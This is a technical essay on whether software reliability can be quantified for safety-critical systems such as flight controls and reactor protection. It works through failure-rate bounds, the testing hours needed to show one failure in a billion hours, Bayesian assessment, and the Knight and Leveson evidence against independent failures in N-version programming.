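The Boeing 787 defect depended only on how long the power had been on. In 2015 the FAA issued a directive because a counter in the software of the aircraft's generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. Each unit would then enter a protective mode and stop its generator from supplying power. The four main units run the same software, so if all four had powered up together, they would shut down together and the aircraft would lose all alternating-current power, whatever the phase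 of flight. Boeing had found the problem in laboratory tests. The FAA required airlines to switch the power off and on at regular intervals until new software was available.

The figure of 248 days fits a counter that stores hundredths of a second as a signed 32-bit integer, a common number format. Such a counter reaches its maximum value, 2,147,483,647, after 248.6 days.

The case illustrates Daniels and Tudor's objection to the idea of a software failure rate. Statistical models usually assume that the chance of failure is the same on every run. In one of their examples, a program adds one to a counter on each run and fails when the counter returns to zero, so it works correctly 65,535 times and is then certain to fail. In another, a program that mishandles leap days starts running on 1 March 2016, runs correctly for 35,040 hours and fails the next day. If a million 787s each ran for one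 day, they would together complete 24 million hours without revealing the aircraft's defect.

A failure rate can still be meaningful in such cases if the operational profile includes the time since the last restart. The rate then depends on how often airlines leave an aircraft powered for more than 248 days, which may be almost never. But the objection shows that hours from short runs cannot replace hours from long ones, and that a tester has to know which features of real use matter.

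The most recent case involved new software on an old aircraft. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down and lost height. The crew diverted to Tampa, where several people went to hospital. On 28 November, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive for the A320 family. EASA named a malfunction of an elevator and aileron computer as a possible contributing factor, and warned that in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could overstress the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, except for short ferry flights to a place where they could do the work.

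Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls needed, and estimated that about 6,000 aircraft were affected. Most only had to go back to an earlier version of the software, but some needed new hardware. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, later questioned the solar explanation because radiation levels were unremarkable on the day of the incident. He thought a single cosmic ray striking the computer was a more likely cause.

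On either account, the disturbance began in the hardware. But most aircraft were fixed by changing the software, so the newer version must have left them more exposed to corrupted data than the older one had. The A320 family had been in airline service since 1988, but that long record did not guarantee that changed code would be safe. Daniels and Tudor argue more generally that test hours support a claim only about the software version tested, running on the same hardware.

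### When the requirement is wrong or missing

Prokop's 55 incidents, which two NASA teams collected over two years, show how often software goes wrong in ways that its programmers did not anticipate. Only eight concern aviation, while 39 concern spacecraft and launch vehicles, so most of the software was never subject to DO-178. The analysts judged that adding some code could have prevented 40% of the incidents, mostly situations that nobody had foreseen or that the requirements did not cover. Ordinary programming mistakes, including timing errors between parallel tasks, accounted for ten of the 55 incidents (18%) according to the results and the full table, though the abstract gives 16%.

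Missing code accounts for an even larger share of the aviation cases. Prokop's table attributes seven of the eight to missing code and none to an ordinary programming mistake. In one case, the F-22 fighter's navigation and communication systems crashed when it crossed the International Date Line on its first overseas deployment in 2007. In another, spikes in sensor data made an Airbus A330 pitch down in 2008, seriously injuring 12 people.

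These percentages describe a list of notable incidents, not a random sample of failures. The teams could include only cases with credible published records, and the categories depend on judgement. Missing checks are also easy to think of after an accident. Prokop doubts that anyone would have written a requirement to handle the date line, and thinks a realistic test flight would have been more likely to expose the problem. In 16% of the incidents, the analysts concluded that nobody could reasonably have known about the problem in advance.

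Rushby concludes from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all failures of flight software come from improper requirements and none from programming errors. Daniels draws a similar conclusion from a list of computer-related incidents on commercial aircraft. In most of them, the software did what a requirement specified, but the requirement was unsafe in some unforeseen situation. The 787 counter overflow was a classic programming mistake, but it isn't an exception to Rushby's conclusion because Boeing caught it before it caused a failure in flight.

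This pattern is partly a result of certification. Under DO-178, most of the effort goes into checking code against requirements, so the mistakes that survive are disproportionately in the requirements. More testing against the same requirements may not reveal them. As Bishop points out, if the specification leaves out some feature of the real world, even a huge number of simulated tests will leave it out too.

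Wrong requirements also produce failures that are hard to notice. In 85% of Prokop's incidents, the software kept running and produced wrong output, while in the other 15% it stopped or went silent. A simple timer can detect a computer that has gone silent but not one that sends a wrong command. Restarting the computer would have solved the problem in only four of the 55 cases.

### Why many defects can cause few failures

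An operating system or a flight program may contain hundreds of defects and still run for years without trouble, because defects differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Edward Adams of IBM published the classic data in 1984, using design errors that customers had reported in IBM software between 1975 and 1980. *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) highlights his finding that a third of the reports concerned faults that would each cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months of operation, or 5,000 years. IBM could see such faults only because it had so many customers. If 5,000 machines run the same program, a fault with an average of 5,000 years between failures shows up about once a year.

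Suppose a program has 33 defects that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years, and two that each cause one every five years. Together, the 33 rare defects cause a failure about once in 150 years, and the two common ones cause one every two and a half years. If the developers fix the two common ones, they remove 6% of the defects but more than 98% of the failures. If they instead fix 30 of the rare ones, users will notice no difference.

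Even one of the rare defects would exceed aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour if it led to a catastrophe each time. Once in 5,000 years is about once in 44 million hours, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 23 times the limit.

### A limit on the failure rate from the number of defects

The failure rate of an undiscovered defect is unknown. *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) shows how to calculate an upper bound on the whole program's failure rate from the number of defects it had at the start and the time it has been in use.

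Suppose that one defect causes failures at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, and that engineers remove it as soon as it causes its first failure. The probability that it is still there after T hours is e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. If it is still there, it adds λ to the program's failure rate. Its expected contribution at that time is therefore

λ × e^(−λT).

A defect with a large λ has almost certainly already caused a failure and been removed, while one with a small λ has probably survived but adds very little. The contribution is greatest between these extremes. Its derivative with respect to λ is e^(−λT) × (1 − λT), which is zero when λ = 1/T, so no defect can contribute more than 1/(eT).

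The table shows the effect after a million hours.

| Failures per hour caused by the defect (λ) | Probability that it is still present | Expected contribution per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | practically zero |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.000045 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.37 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.90 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.99 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁹ |

If the program started with N defects, the expected failure rate after T hours is at most the sum of their largest possible contributions:

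failure rate ≤ N / (eT).

For ten defects and a million hours of operation, the limit is 10 / (2.718 × 1,000,000), or about 3.7 failures per million hours. The program would have to run for about 3.7 billion hours to lower the limit to one failure per billion hours. A fleet of 5,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 245 years to accumulate that many hours.

The formula explains how a program can contain many defects and still be dependable after long use. It also explains why further improvement is slow, since doubling the hours of use only halves the limit on the failure rate, and the remaining defects are increasingly those that almost never cause a failure. The actual failure rate may be far below the limit, but the formula cannot show that it is.

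A developer also needs a value for N, and can estimate it by multiplying the size of the program by the defect density of similar projects. Ladkin cites 0.22 defects per thousand lines for SHOLIS, a system of 27,000 lines that Praxis built to help helicopters land on ships. A program of that size and density would have about six defects, and the limit after a million hours would be 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. For a program with 300 defects, close to the number in the Shuttle software in 1986, the limit would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Rushby notes that flight software has historically doubled in size every two years. If the defect density stays the same, each doubling also doubles N and the hours needed to reach any given limit.

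### Where the limit breaks down

The derivation assumes that engineers notice every failure and remove its cause at once, that removing one defect leaves the others unchanged, and that the operational profile stays the same. Real projects break all three assumptions to some degree. The Shuttle team, for example, did not correct every error it found. Bishop and Bloomfield argued that such violations might not change the predictions much. The second assumption is especially doubtful for a neural network controller that engineers correct by retraining, because changing the weights to fix one response can alter many others.

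A change in the operational profile can have a worse effect. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, calculated how the limit on a program's failure rate changes when the program starts to use different parts of its code. In one example, a program always runs ten lines of common code and then one of two ten-line branches. During testing, 99% of the runs take the first branch and 1% take the second. In service the runs split evenly, so the second branch runs 50 times as often as it did in testing. Testing had little chance of revealing any defects in that branch, and the limit for the whole program rises by a factor of 17. If the testers had split the runs evenly, the limit would have stayed the same whichever branch the users preferred.

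Bishop also compared the theory with field data from a commercial teleswitch, a remotely controlled electrical switch. The time between failures generally grew with use, as the formula predicts, but reliability dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of use. Bishop suggests that the product moved from field trials to full operation at that point, and its operational profile changed.

The limit is also pessimistic by design, because it assumes that every defect has the failure rate that is worst for the moment of interest. In Adams's data, failure rates vary widely. Bishop and Bloomfield's later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, assumes instead that the logarithms of the failure rates follow a bell curve, as earlier research had suggested. Most defects then have failure rates well away from the worst value, so the limit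 is lower. However, this lower limit depends on an additional assumption about undiscovered defects.

### From failures to accidents

A failure rate of a few per million hours would be alarming if every failure caused a crash, so Bishop extended the reasoning to accidents across a fleet. Suppose engineers have a 10% chance of diagnosing and fixing a dangerous fault each time it causes a failure. On average, the fault will cause ten failures. If backups and pilots prevent all but one in 1,000 failures from becoming an accident, the fault will cause an expected 0.01 accidents over the life of the fleet. This result does not depend on the size of the fleet or on how often the fault causes a failure, provided that airlines ground their aircraft while engineers work on each fix.

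If the aircraft keep flying during a three-month repair, Bishop's example gives 0.021 accidents instead. That is 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour over the fleet's 16 million hours, close to the aviation target. Without repairs, the rate would be 10⁻⁷ per hour. Early passengers carry more of the risk, because the fault is most likely to be present when the aircraft is new. Bishop acknowledged that standards and regulators did not accept this kind of argument.

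The 737 MAX shows how much depends on the figure of one in 1,000. Two of the three flights known to have had the malfunction crashed. On the other flight, the crew switched off the electric trim and landed safely, but the same aircraft crashed the next day with a different crew. Airlines kept flying the model while Boeing worked on a correction, and the second crash came 19 weeks after the first.

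## How much testing would show a failure rate of one in a billion hours?

Service records show how dependable a program is only after passengers have relied on it for years. Regulators have to decide before then, so ideally a developer would run new software for long enough to measure its failure rate. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long that would take. They define *ultra-high reliability* as a failure rate below one in ten million per hour, and conclude that no practical amount of testing can demonstrate it for software that controls something in real time. Their argument treats the program as a black box that receives inputs and returns outputs, so it applies to trained neural networks as well as hand-written code.

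### From one input to a ten-hour flight

A flight-control program repeats the same calculation ten or more times a second, each time with new inputs. Suppose that it fails on each input with the same small probability p, whatever happened before. The probability that it handles n inputs correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the program receives K inputs per hour, a flight of t hours involves n = Kt inputs. When p is tiny and n is large, (1 − p)ⁿ is almost exactly e^(−Ktp), which gives

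probability of failure in t hours ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp).

Engineers use the same exponential model for hardware that fails at a constant rate. Here the failure rate is Kp per hour, and the mean time to failure is 1/(Kp).

Butler and Finelli set a target of one failure in a billion flights of ten hours each. That is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, ten times stricter than the aviation limit for a catastrophic condition. At ten inputs a second, the program receives 360,000 inputs in ten hours. For such a small target, 1 − e^(−Ktp) is practically equal to Ktp, so

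p = 10⁻⁹ / 360,000 = 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

To meet the target, the program can fail on no more than about one input in 360 trillion. Assuming that p, the probability of failure on each input, is constant makes the testers' job easier than it would really be, because if p changed during the flight, they would have to estimate it separately for each stage.

### Waiting for the first failure

At 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour, the mean time to failure is ten billion hours. Testers can shorten the wait by running many copies at once on different inputs:

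| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli noted that the cost of fault-tolerant systems rarely allows testers to run more than ten copies.

Even then, one failure is weak evidence. Suppose the testers set the pass mark so that a program exactly on target would pass 95% of the time. If they stop at the first failure, a program with ten times the target failure rate would also pass more than half the time. To reject the worse program about 99% of the time, they would have to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

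### Three failure-free hours for each hour claimed

Testers don't have to wait for a failure. They can run the program for a fixed time and, if it never fails, work out which failure rates the result makes implausible. If the true rate is λ per hour, the probability of T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence, they choose T so that a program with a failure rate exactly at the limit would get through the test only 5% of the time:

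e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3.0 / λ.

Since 1/λ is the mean time to failure, the program must run without failure for about three times the mean time to failure that the developer claims, at 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the factor is ln(100), or about 4.6. Showing at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore takes about three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for one copy. A perfect program would need just as much testing, because the testers can't otherwise distinguish it from one that fails once in a billion hours.

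The same rule applies to systems that act on demand, with demands counted instead of hours. For 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, testers need about 4,600 demands without a failure.

Two published tables apply this rule to the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, but their figures differ by a factor of ten. One is in an annex to the standard, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce. The other is by Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. For software in continuous use, they require these numbers of failure-free hours at 95% confidence:

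| Safety integrity level | Band of dangerous failures per hour | Hours in IEC 61508 | Hours in Ladkin and Littlewood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁵ |

The arithmetic in both columns is right. Each band covers a factor of ten, and the annex multiplies from the strict end while Ladkin and Littlewood multiply from the loose end. For level 4, the annex asks for enough hours to demonstrate 10⁻⁹ per hour, and Ladkin and Littlewood ask for enough to demonstrate 10⁻⁸. The shorter test is enough to show that a failure rate is no worse than the band allows. The longer one shows that it is at least as good as the best rate in the band. (The annex's figure for level 1 at 99% confidence, 4.6 × 10⁵ hours, looks like a misprint for 4.6 × 10⁶, because higher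 confidence can't need fewer hours.)

The choice of table can decide whether a product qualifies. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, describes a typical client who has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it at level 3. The client has more than enough hours for level 3 under the looser table, but only enough for level 2 under the annex.

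### Why fixing bugs does not escape the limit

Developers usually fix each bug that causes a failure during testing, so the program improves as testing goes on. *Reliability growth models* use the times between successive failures to estimate how reliable the latest version is and how quickly it will improve. They can work well for modest reliability targets. Littlewood (2000) reports in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that they now give accurate predictions in many cases, if the test inputs represent real use.

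Butler and Finelli checked whether such a model could reach the aviation range. They used data on six programs from Nagel and Skrivan's 1982 report for NASA. As the experimenters removed bugs from program A1, its probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug to 0.00077 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities. On this line, removing each further bug cuts the failure probability to about a quarter.

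If the line is extended, it falls below 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ once the developers have removed 23 bugs. The 23rd bug would cause a failure on only about one input in 107 trillion, so at ten inputs a second it would take an average of 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

The extrapolation is bold. It goes from six measurements to a value eleven orders of magnitude below the lowest, and even at the sixth bug the line gives only a third of the measured value. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the line. To reach the target failure rate, developers have to find every bug that would exceed it on its own, and a bug only slightly above the target takes almost as long to appear as a failure of the finished program. In A1, the last bug is 3.4 times as frequent as the target allows, so finding it takes a little under a third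 of the 1.14 million years in the life-test table.

Real projects show the same slowdown at much lower levels of reliability. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) follows the debugging of a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, it was 1,054 seconds. The developers had tested for nearly twelve times as long for a less than fourfold gain in reliability, because the remaining bugs caused failures less and less often.

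Most growth models also assume that every fix works, or average out the occasional bad one, which is a weakness at any level of reliability. In a safety-critical system, the latest fix could have introduced a fault worse than the old one, and the earlier failures contain no information about it. Littlewood's cautious solution is to treat the program as new after each fix and count only the failure-free time since then. A developer who corrects a neural network by retraining it would therefore have to restart the count each time.

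### Faster tests and slower systems

The statistical argument sets the number of inputs that a program must handle, so the test takes less time if testers can run inputs faster or if the system receives fewer of them in use. Let R be the time needed to test one input and P the permitted probability of failure in a mission of t hours. Then

expected time to the first failure ≈ R × K × t / P.

Butler and Finelli kept R at a tenth of a second and varied the rate at which the system receives inputs, again for a target of 10⁻⁹ in ten hours:

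| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Testing can therefore demonstrate ultra-high reliability for a system that acts once a day or once a month, if each test takes a fraction of a second. A flight-control system needs ten inputs a second, and its designers can do little to reduce that rate. Butler and Finelli also thought the table's lower rows were optimistic, because slow systems usually do more computation on each input and testers have to check every answer. Fixing bugs during an accelerated test still isn't enough. For a version of A1 that receives one input a minute, with tests running 1,000 times faster than real time and a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the last bug would take 42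 years to appear.

Emergency shutdown systems are easier to test, because they act rarely and have looser targets. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, the primary protection system contains about 100,000 lines of software. The original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software.

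The regulators accepted the looser figure based on the development process and static analysis. Engineers ran the statistical tests only after the reactor had its licence. Bishop and colleagues report that these tests supported a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, whereas Littlewood, a co-author, had earlier described a test long enough to support one in 10,000. Testing can feasibly support either claim, since the stricter one needs about 46,000 failure-free demands at 99% confidence.

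Computers have also become much faster since 1993. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes how the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory tested a control algorithm already in service, running 320 cases a second on each processor core. Most of the time went on the *test oracle*, the program that checks whether each answer is correct. Without it, one core could run about a million cases a second.

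At 320 cases a second per core, 32 cores could try every combination of three 8-bit integers and three true-or-false inputs in under four hours. After such a test, nobody needs a statistical argument about untested inputs. But each additional 8-bit input multiplies the number of combinations by 256, so one more would raise the time to about 39 days, and two more to 27 years.

These speeds also make much larger statistical tests possible. Three billion hours at ten inputs a second is about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ inputs. At a million inputs a second on each core, 32 cores could run them in 39 days. Running the oracle as well would take the same 32 cores more than 300 years, but 10,000 cores could finish in about one year. These figures are for a small algorithm. Tests of real flight software would run more slowly because it responds to long sequences of inputs. Even so, computing power is no longer the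 only obstacle to such testing, and it isn't always the main one.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge this change in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their earlier work. They argue that once very long simulated tests become feasible, confidence depends more on whether the test equipment and the oracle are trustworthy. A trustworthy oracle is especially difficult to provide for learned policies. Testing a network that keeps a car in its lane, for example, would require a reliable way to judge 10¹⁴ steering angles.

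### What a clean test justifies expecting

The calculations so far have used only the test results, but engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. *Bayesian inference* uses the test result to update a person's earlier belief, called the *prior*, into a new one, called the *posterior*. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini used it to calculate what engineers can justifiably expect of a program after a failure-free test.

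They began with an observer who has no idea of the failure rate λ and gives every possible value equal weight. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer's belief about λ follows the curve t₀ × e^(−λt₀). For a given λ, the probability of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt). Averaging this over all values of λ gives

probability of another t failure-free hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The program therefore has a 50% chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours, a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 and about a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. The chance of failure in the next hour falls to one in a billion only after about a billion hours without failure.

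A less ignorant observer might do better. Littlewood and Strigini described prior beliefs about λ with a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a and b. The probability of surviving another t hours then becomes

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

Suppose the observer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the program has an even chance of running for another million. One prior that gives this result has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. But an observer with that prior already gave the program a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began, so the test raised the figure by only about four percentage points. Other priors that lead to the same conclusion require even more initial confidence. With a = 0.5, the starting figure is 49.9%.

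Such a strong prior needs its own evidence. A developer might point to the past success of the method used to build the system. If that method has produced n systems that all met the target, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the probability that the next system will also meet the target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next system falls short. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this calculation optimistic, because new projects differ from old ones and developers seldom have figures showing that their earlier systems met such targets.

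In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) found that prior knowledge can help substantially in assessing self-driving cars if the design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing. This condition is harder to meet for a learned policy than for conventional software, because no requirement explains a network's individual weights.

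### A worked case of conservative Bayesian inference

Few experts can express their beliefs as a complete prior distribution, and a prior chosen for convenience may be too optimistic. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a few beliefs that the expert can defend. It then uses the prior that gives the most pessimistic result while remaining consistent with those beliefs.

In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% confident that a system's probability of failure on demand is at most 0.0005, or one in 2,000. The worst prior that fits this statement gives a 99% chance that the probability is exactly 0.0005 and a 1% chance that the system always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand is therefore

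0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495.

This is 21 times the expert's figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. To claim a failure probability of one in 1,000 this way, without any testing, an expert would need to be 99.91% confident that the probability is no higher than one in 10,000.

Now suppose the system handles 50 demands correctly, so it clearly doesn't always fail. The most damaging possibility left is a system that is unreliable but could still plausibly have passed the test. The calculation puts its failure probability at about 0.0202, or one demand in 50. Such a system would survive 50 demands about 36% of the time, so the expert's doubt shrinks from 1% to about 0.37%. The probability of failure on the next demand becomes

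0.9963 × 0.0005 + 0.0037 × 0.0202 ≈ 0.000573.

Fifty successful demands have reduced the figure by a factor of 18. Further successes bring it closer to 0.0005 but never below it, because the worst prior puts all of the expert's 99% confidence at that value. This limit disappears if the expert also gives some probability, however small, to the system having no faults, because each success then makes that more likely. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to judge whether a simple, formally verified system might be perfect than to say how rarely a complex one fails.

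More cautious assumptions require a longer test. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers the claim that a system has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands. An assessor who initially gives equal weight to every failure probability needs 4,602 demands without a failure to support the claim. A more cautious assessor keeps only three numbers from that prior, which are the chances that the failure probability is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or above one in 10,000. In the worst case that fits those numbers, this assessor needs 46,861 demands without a failure.

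Salako and Muhammad also calculated how a failure during the test affects the amount of testing required. They cite Littlewood and Wright's demonstration that, after the fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the old results and assume the fix changed nothing than to restart the count. With one failure, the required total rises to 9,229 demands under the equal-weight prior and 52,320 under the conservative one. For some choices of the three ranges, a single failure rules out the claim, however long the system then runs without another. Salako and Muhammad still regard ultra-high reliability as often infeasible to demonstrate, because the result would depend heavily on the assessor's prior beliefs.

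### Should anyone quantify software reliability?

Daniels and Tudor argue that, in general, nobody should assume software has a constant chance of failure. Their examples of counters and leap years undermine that assumption, and they also point out that defects cluster. In one numerical library, about 80% of the components had no known defects. A tester who finds a defect should therefore expect others nearby, but Daniels and Tudor know of no model of failures over time that allows for this.

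They would rather put the effort into better requirements and mathematical proof. As evidence, they cite a trial on automotive software containing 48 planted errors. A human reviewer, a person using a commercial checking tool and a person using a formal tool from Tudor's company each found all 48. The formal tool was 60–80% faster and exposed a 49th error that nobody had planted. The trial is evidence that the tool finds mistakes efficiently, but it did not measure how often the corrected software would fail.

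Littlewood had already explained why describing how often software fails requires a probability, despite the objection that its failures are "systematic" rather than random. A faulty program does fail every time it receives the same triggering input in the same state, but nobody knows when those circumstances will next arise.

Ladkin and Littlewood defend the statistical models only under strict conditions. The program's past must not affect its chance of failing on the next run, testers must detect every failure, and future inputs must follow the same distribution as the test inputs. Even the developers may not know which conditions matter. In one assessment, the developers assured the assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

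A reactor protection system that returns to the same starting state after every demand can meet these conditions, but the client's operating system almost certainly can't, despite its 100 million hours. Ladkin argues that the sequence of inputs in each run, from start-up to shutdown, is unlikely ever to recur, so the client has no practical way to show that future use will match the past. Daniels and Tudor accept that the models may suit a simple safety interlock that stores nothing between runs. The two sides therefore agree on more cases than their conclusions suggest, and differ mainly over whether an uncertain number is better than none.

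Ashmore argues that even a rough estimate of a program's failure probability can help engineers choose which component to improve. Suppose a dangerous event occurs if a program and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a separate part fails. The backup's failure probability is 10⁻² and the separate part's is 10⁻⁵. Analysts sometimes give software an absurdly low figure, such as 10⁻³¹, because they have nothing better. The separate part then appears to cause nearly all the risk, so engineers will try to improve it first. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, and it fails independently of its backup, the probability that both fail is 10⁻⁴, ten times the figure for the separate part. The engineers would then be working on the wrong component, and an estimate within a factor of ten would be enough to correct the mistake. Ashmore doesn't expect such estimates to be practical for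 all software, and regards millions of hours of real-time testing as barely plausible.

In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini noted that some people had used their work to defend certification without failure rates, on the grounds that nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹ anyway. They rejected that conclusion because anyone who prefers one way of assuring software to another has to argue that it will lead to fewer accidents, which is a claim about probability. They also denied having set a universal limit on what anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, but targets had become stricter without matching progress in the evidence. Sizewell B's protection system as a whole had needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand. For a new British reactor design, the figure was 10⁻⁹, which would take three billion failure-free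 demands to demonstrate by testing alone.

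## Do separately built programs or separately trained networks fail independently?

Engineers could avoid a test of three billion demands if they could combine several programs, each only as reliable as a practical test can confirm, and multiply their failure probabilities as they do for hydraulic pumps. In *multi-version programming*, also called N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification. All the versions run on the same inputs, and a voter outputs the answer that most of them give. Engineers hope that the teams will make different mistakes, so that the majority is still right when one version is wrong.

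### What independence would make possible

Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs. The voted system fails when at least two of them fail on the same run, called a *coincident failure*. If the versions fail independently, any given pair fails together with probability 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹². There are three pairs, so the system fails about three times in a trillion runs.

Testers could check each version at 95% confidence with about three million failure-free runs, which would take 35 days at one run a second. Demonstrating the reliability claimed for the voted system by testing it directly would take about 32,000 years. The claim therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli calculate that without this assumption, the chance of a system failure in a one-hour flight could be anything from zero to about 1%.

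### Why testing cannot confirm it

Let E₁, E₂ and E₃ be the events that versions 1, 2 and 3 fail on a given run. Then

P(system fails) = P(E₁ and E₂) + P(E₁ and E₃) + P(E₂ and E₃) − 2 × P(all three fail).

The last term corrects for counting a triple failure three times, once for each pair. The system fails whenever two versions fail together, so no pair's term can be larger than the system's failure probability. If the limit is 10⁻⁹ for a one-hour flight and the versions run once a second, each pair must fail together less than once in 3.6 trillion runs.

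Butler and Finelli split each pair's term into two parts:

P(E₁ and E₂) = P(E₁) × P(E₂) + [P(E₁ and E₂) − P(E₁) × P(E₂)].

Testers can estimate the product by testing the versions separately. The bracketed term is zero if the versions fail independently, and otherwise it adds directly to the system's failure probability. To show it is small enough, testers would have to measure events rarer than one in a trillion or test the whole system for as long as before. Butler and Finelli allowed that someone might find a formula containing only measurable quantities, but they saw no way to validate one by experiment.

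Versions can pass a long test without a coincident failure and still be far from independent. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and coincident failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing then has a 92% chance of showing no coincident failure. Testers who took this as evidence of independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, when the true rate is 10⁻⁵, more than 300 times as high. If each version failed ten times less often and coincident failures were a hundred times rarer, a century of testing would have the same 92% chance of showing none.

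### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Researchers can still refute independence for programs that fail often enough to observe, as Knight and Leveson did in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, worked separately to write 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data and 15 geometrical conditions whether to launch an interceptor. Each also had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same mistakes from every program. The researchers then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

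Most of the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007 per input. But 1,255 inputs caused two or more programs to fail. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the data, gives 127 as the number expected if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic about 100 standard deviations from the expected value. More than half of the 1,255 inputs caused at least three programs to fail, and two inputs caused eight to fail.

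Contact between students is unlikely to explain the shared faults, because all of them involved programs from both universities. Some programmers, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be either 0 or 180 degrees. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding errors. Other coincident failures came from mistakes in unrelated parts of the programs that happened to affect the same inputs.

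Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to devise multi-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment, arguing that the problem was small, the students had worked without a rigorous method and the acceptance tests were too short. They also cited their own experiment, in which identical faults were rare among six versions written in six programming languages.

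In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults rather than coincident failures, and so had not tested independence. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. Professional experience did not obviously prevent coincident failures. One participant with more than ten years of it wrote a program that failed on some of the same inputs as a program by a student who had none.

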